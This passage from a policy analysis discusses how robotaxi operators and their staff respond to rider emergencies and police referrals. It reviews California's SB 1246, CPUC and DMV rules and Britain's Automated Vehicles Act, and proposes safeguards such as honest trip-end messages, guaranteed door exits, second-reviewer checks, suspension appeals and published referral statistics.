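- For an apparent gun or a serious assault, staff call 911 immediately.
- For dangerous behavior such as sitting on a window ledge, they warn the riders and look for a safe place to stop, then call if the danger continues.
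- For damage to the car, they tell the rider to stop, save the video and normally report it afterwards.
- For minor offenses such as drinking, they warn the rider or end the trip, and involve the police only if someone is at risk.

Some riders might learn to stop just short of the conduct that leads to a police call. That is a minor drawback if it means they put a knife away or climb back inside the car. A more serious problem is that no list of such conduct can cover every situation. Staff should be able to depart from the list if they record their reasons, so that someone can later check whether they treated similar riders alike.

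A dispatcher who saw the video could question the operator's description before sending officers. In San Mateo, the video might have shown how young the riders looked, although the dispatcher could also have mistaken the painted toy for a real gun. The operator would need a secure video link to every 911 center in its service area. Sending one or two still images would be simpler and would expose less of the ride, but police would still see inside the cabin before a judge had approved it.

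Riders are usually the best people to call for help when the danger comes from outside the car or from another passenger. A single button could call 911, send the car's location and connect the rider to support, but it would not help when a lone rider is causing the danger.

Doug Fulop wanted more than a way to call for help. "As passengers, we deserve more safety than that," he told the New York Times, in the article The Star reprinted. But a frightened rider with a button to drive the car toward people could injure bystanders. It makes more sense to let riders control the doors and horn and call for help, and to leave any decision to move the car to software or trained staff.

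These arrangements can also work together, with software and riders alerting staff, staff applying a published threshold, and a dispatcher deciding what response to send. Once officers arrive, they decide whether they have grounds to detain anyone.

### What the new rules require

Since July 2026, California law has required operators to keep a telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilize the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the law's text.

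The law counts 911 dispatchers as emergency officials, so a rider under attack can call 911 and the dispatcher can ask the operator to move the car. This option did not exist during the attacks on Fulop in January and Watson in May. It may not help much even now, because the law doesn't make clear whether an operator must offer all three options. The law also doesn't require staff to move a car when someone is standing in its way.

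Police could use the same power against riders. They can ask staff to immobilize a car, and the law doesn't specify how strong their suspicion must be, although constitutional limits on seizures still apply. Riders have no matching right to reach someone within 30 seconds, because the CPUC sets no time limit for answering them.

A second law, SB 1246, will add to these duties from July 2028. The state enacted it on September 30, 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Operators will have to send a technician immediately when a stuck car needs help on site or when an emergency official asks for one. A city or county will be able to seek up to $5,000 for each failure to send one, and up to $10,000 for a car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

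That duty might bring a technician to a car immobilized by an attack, but the technician's main job is to deal with the car. The law doesn't require the technician to protect or speak to riders. It does require remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a license valid in California, but this rule doesn't cover remote assistance or rider support staff.

The bill's supporters were mostly concerned about blocked roads and emergency access. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor*, a release from Senator Dave Cortese's office, cites a San Francisco power outage in December 2025 that reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymos. Emergency responders trying to reach robotaxi companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. SEIU California, a service workers' union, sponsored the bill, and police chiefs' and firefighters' associations supported it. These groups had good reasons to want better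 contact with operators, but none represents riders.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) opposed the bill as too rigid and preferred performance standards, which set a result and let companies decide how to achieve it. An earlier version of the bill would have required one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis. Waymo would have needed about 700 people on duty to run all of its roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles. The enacted law has no such ratio. A time limit for answering riders would fit Reason's approach better, because the operator could choose how to meet it.

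The DMV's new regulations also cover remote operation and dealings with first responders, according to a background paper from the Assembly Committee on Transportation. At the CPUC, Baker proposed in September 2026 to require operators to submit updated safety and notice-and-consent plans whenever they add a new type of vehicle. Commissioners could vote on it from October 8. Even if they adopted it, operators would not have to tell riders when staff watch the cabin or call the police.

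Congress has focused more on vehicles than on how staff treat riders. Neither the House bill on electronic door latches nor the SELF DRIVE Act appears to set a threshold for reporting riders to the police.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created permits for automated passenger services. Each permit must require the operator to publish reports on matters including how it safeguards passengers, and local licensing authorities must consent to services that resemble taxis. Under the Act, the operator decides when to call the police unless its permit adds conditions. The published reports would let riders compare companies, but figures on what staff actually did would be much more useful than a general description of safeguards.

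### Possible safeguards and what they would cost

None of these rules requires operators to explain a stop honestly or tell riders that they may leave. Weinstein's criticism of the false breakdown supports such a requirement, although Weinstein doesn't propose a specific rule. The CPUC could add this requirement to what a Passenger Safety Plan must contain.

The message would be easy to provide: "Your trip has ended because of a safety concern. You may leave when it is safe." The car should speak it as well as show it on the screen, because the CPUC requires safety measures to be accessible to passengers with vision impairments. Staff could leave out the reason if they believed a rider had a gun and might react violently, but they should not invent a false one.

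If staff are honest with the riders they report, some suspects will leave before the police arrive. That hardly matters for a rider who slashed a seat, since the operator has the account details and the video. It matters much more if someone with a real gun walks into a shopping center. Letting staff mislead riders only when there is an apparent weapon would address that danger.

**A guaranteed exit** has more formal support, from the petition NHTSA granted in July and the House bill on door latches. Both concern new hardware, but regulators could act sooner by banning operators' staff from disabling the inside handles of a stopped car, perhaps with a brief exception to keep a young child out of traffic. A mechanical release would also limit what a hacker could do to riders.

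A second employee could review the video before or during a call to the police, though no one appears to advocate this publicly. Suppose, as an invented example, that one agent recognizes 95% of real guns and mistakes 20% of toys for guns. If two such agents judge independently and must agree before anyone calls, they report only 4% of the toys but miss about 10% of the real guns, compared with 5% for one agent.

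Two people looking at the same blurred image would often make the same mistake, which reduces the benefit of a second reviewer. If a rider appears to have a gun, it would be better for one agent to call the police immediately while the other checks the video and corrects the report if necessary. For property damage, the agents have time to finish the review before calling.

Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock would cost about $350,000 a year at an assumed $40 an hour, or a little more than one cent per ride at 500,000 rides a week. A large operator would probably need several reviewers at busy times, but the cost would still be small compared with the fare.

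Riders also need a way to challenge an account suspension. The CPUC requires operators to collect, answer and keep complaints, but its list of requirements doesn't include an independent appeal. In a fair process, the company would tell the rider which rule it thinks they broke, preserve the relevant video and have someone new decide the appeal. Staff may need to blur other passengers before showing the rider the recording.

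Losing an account could be serious for someone who cannot drive. The National Federation of the Blind of California and LightHouse for the Blind supported Waymo's expansion. If one ride in 10,000 led to a suspension and every suspended rider appealed, Waymo would have about 50 appeals a week. At half an hour each, they would take about 25 hours of staff time a week, less than one full-time job.

Publishing police referrals would make it possible to test how well this works. Public comments in the California Public Utilities Commission's rulemaking asked for more transparency about robotaxi services, though not specifically about calls to the police. SB 1246 already requires quarterly statistics on emergency responses, broken down by company, and the commission collects data on individual incidents. Either system could record why the operator called, whether staff checked the video first,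 and whether police found what staff had reported.

Most of the cost would be staff time to follow up with police and classify the results. Publishing totals by city and quarter, with very small numbers combined, would reduce the risk of identifying riders. The figures should include calls where police found nothing.
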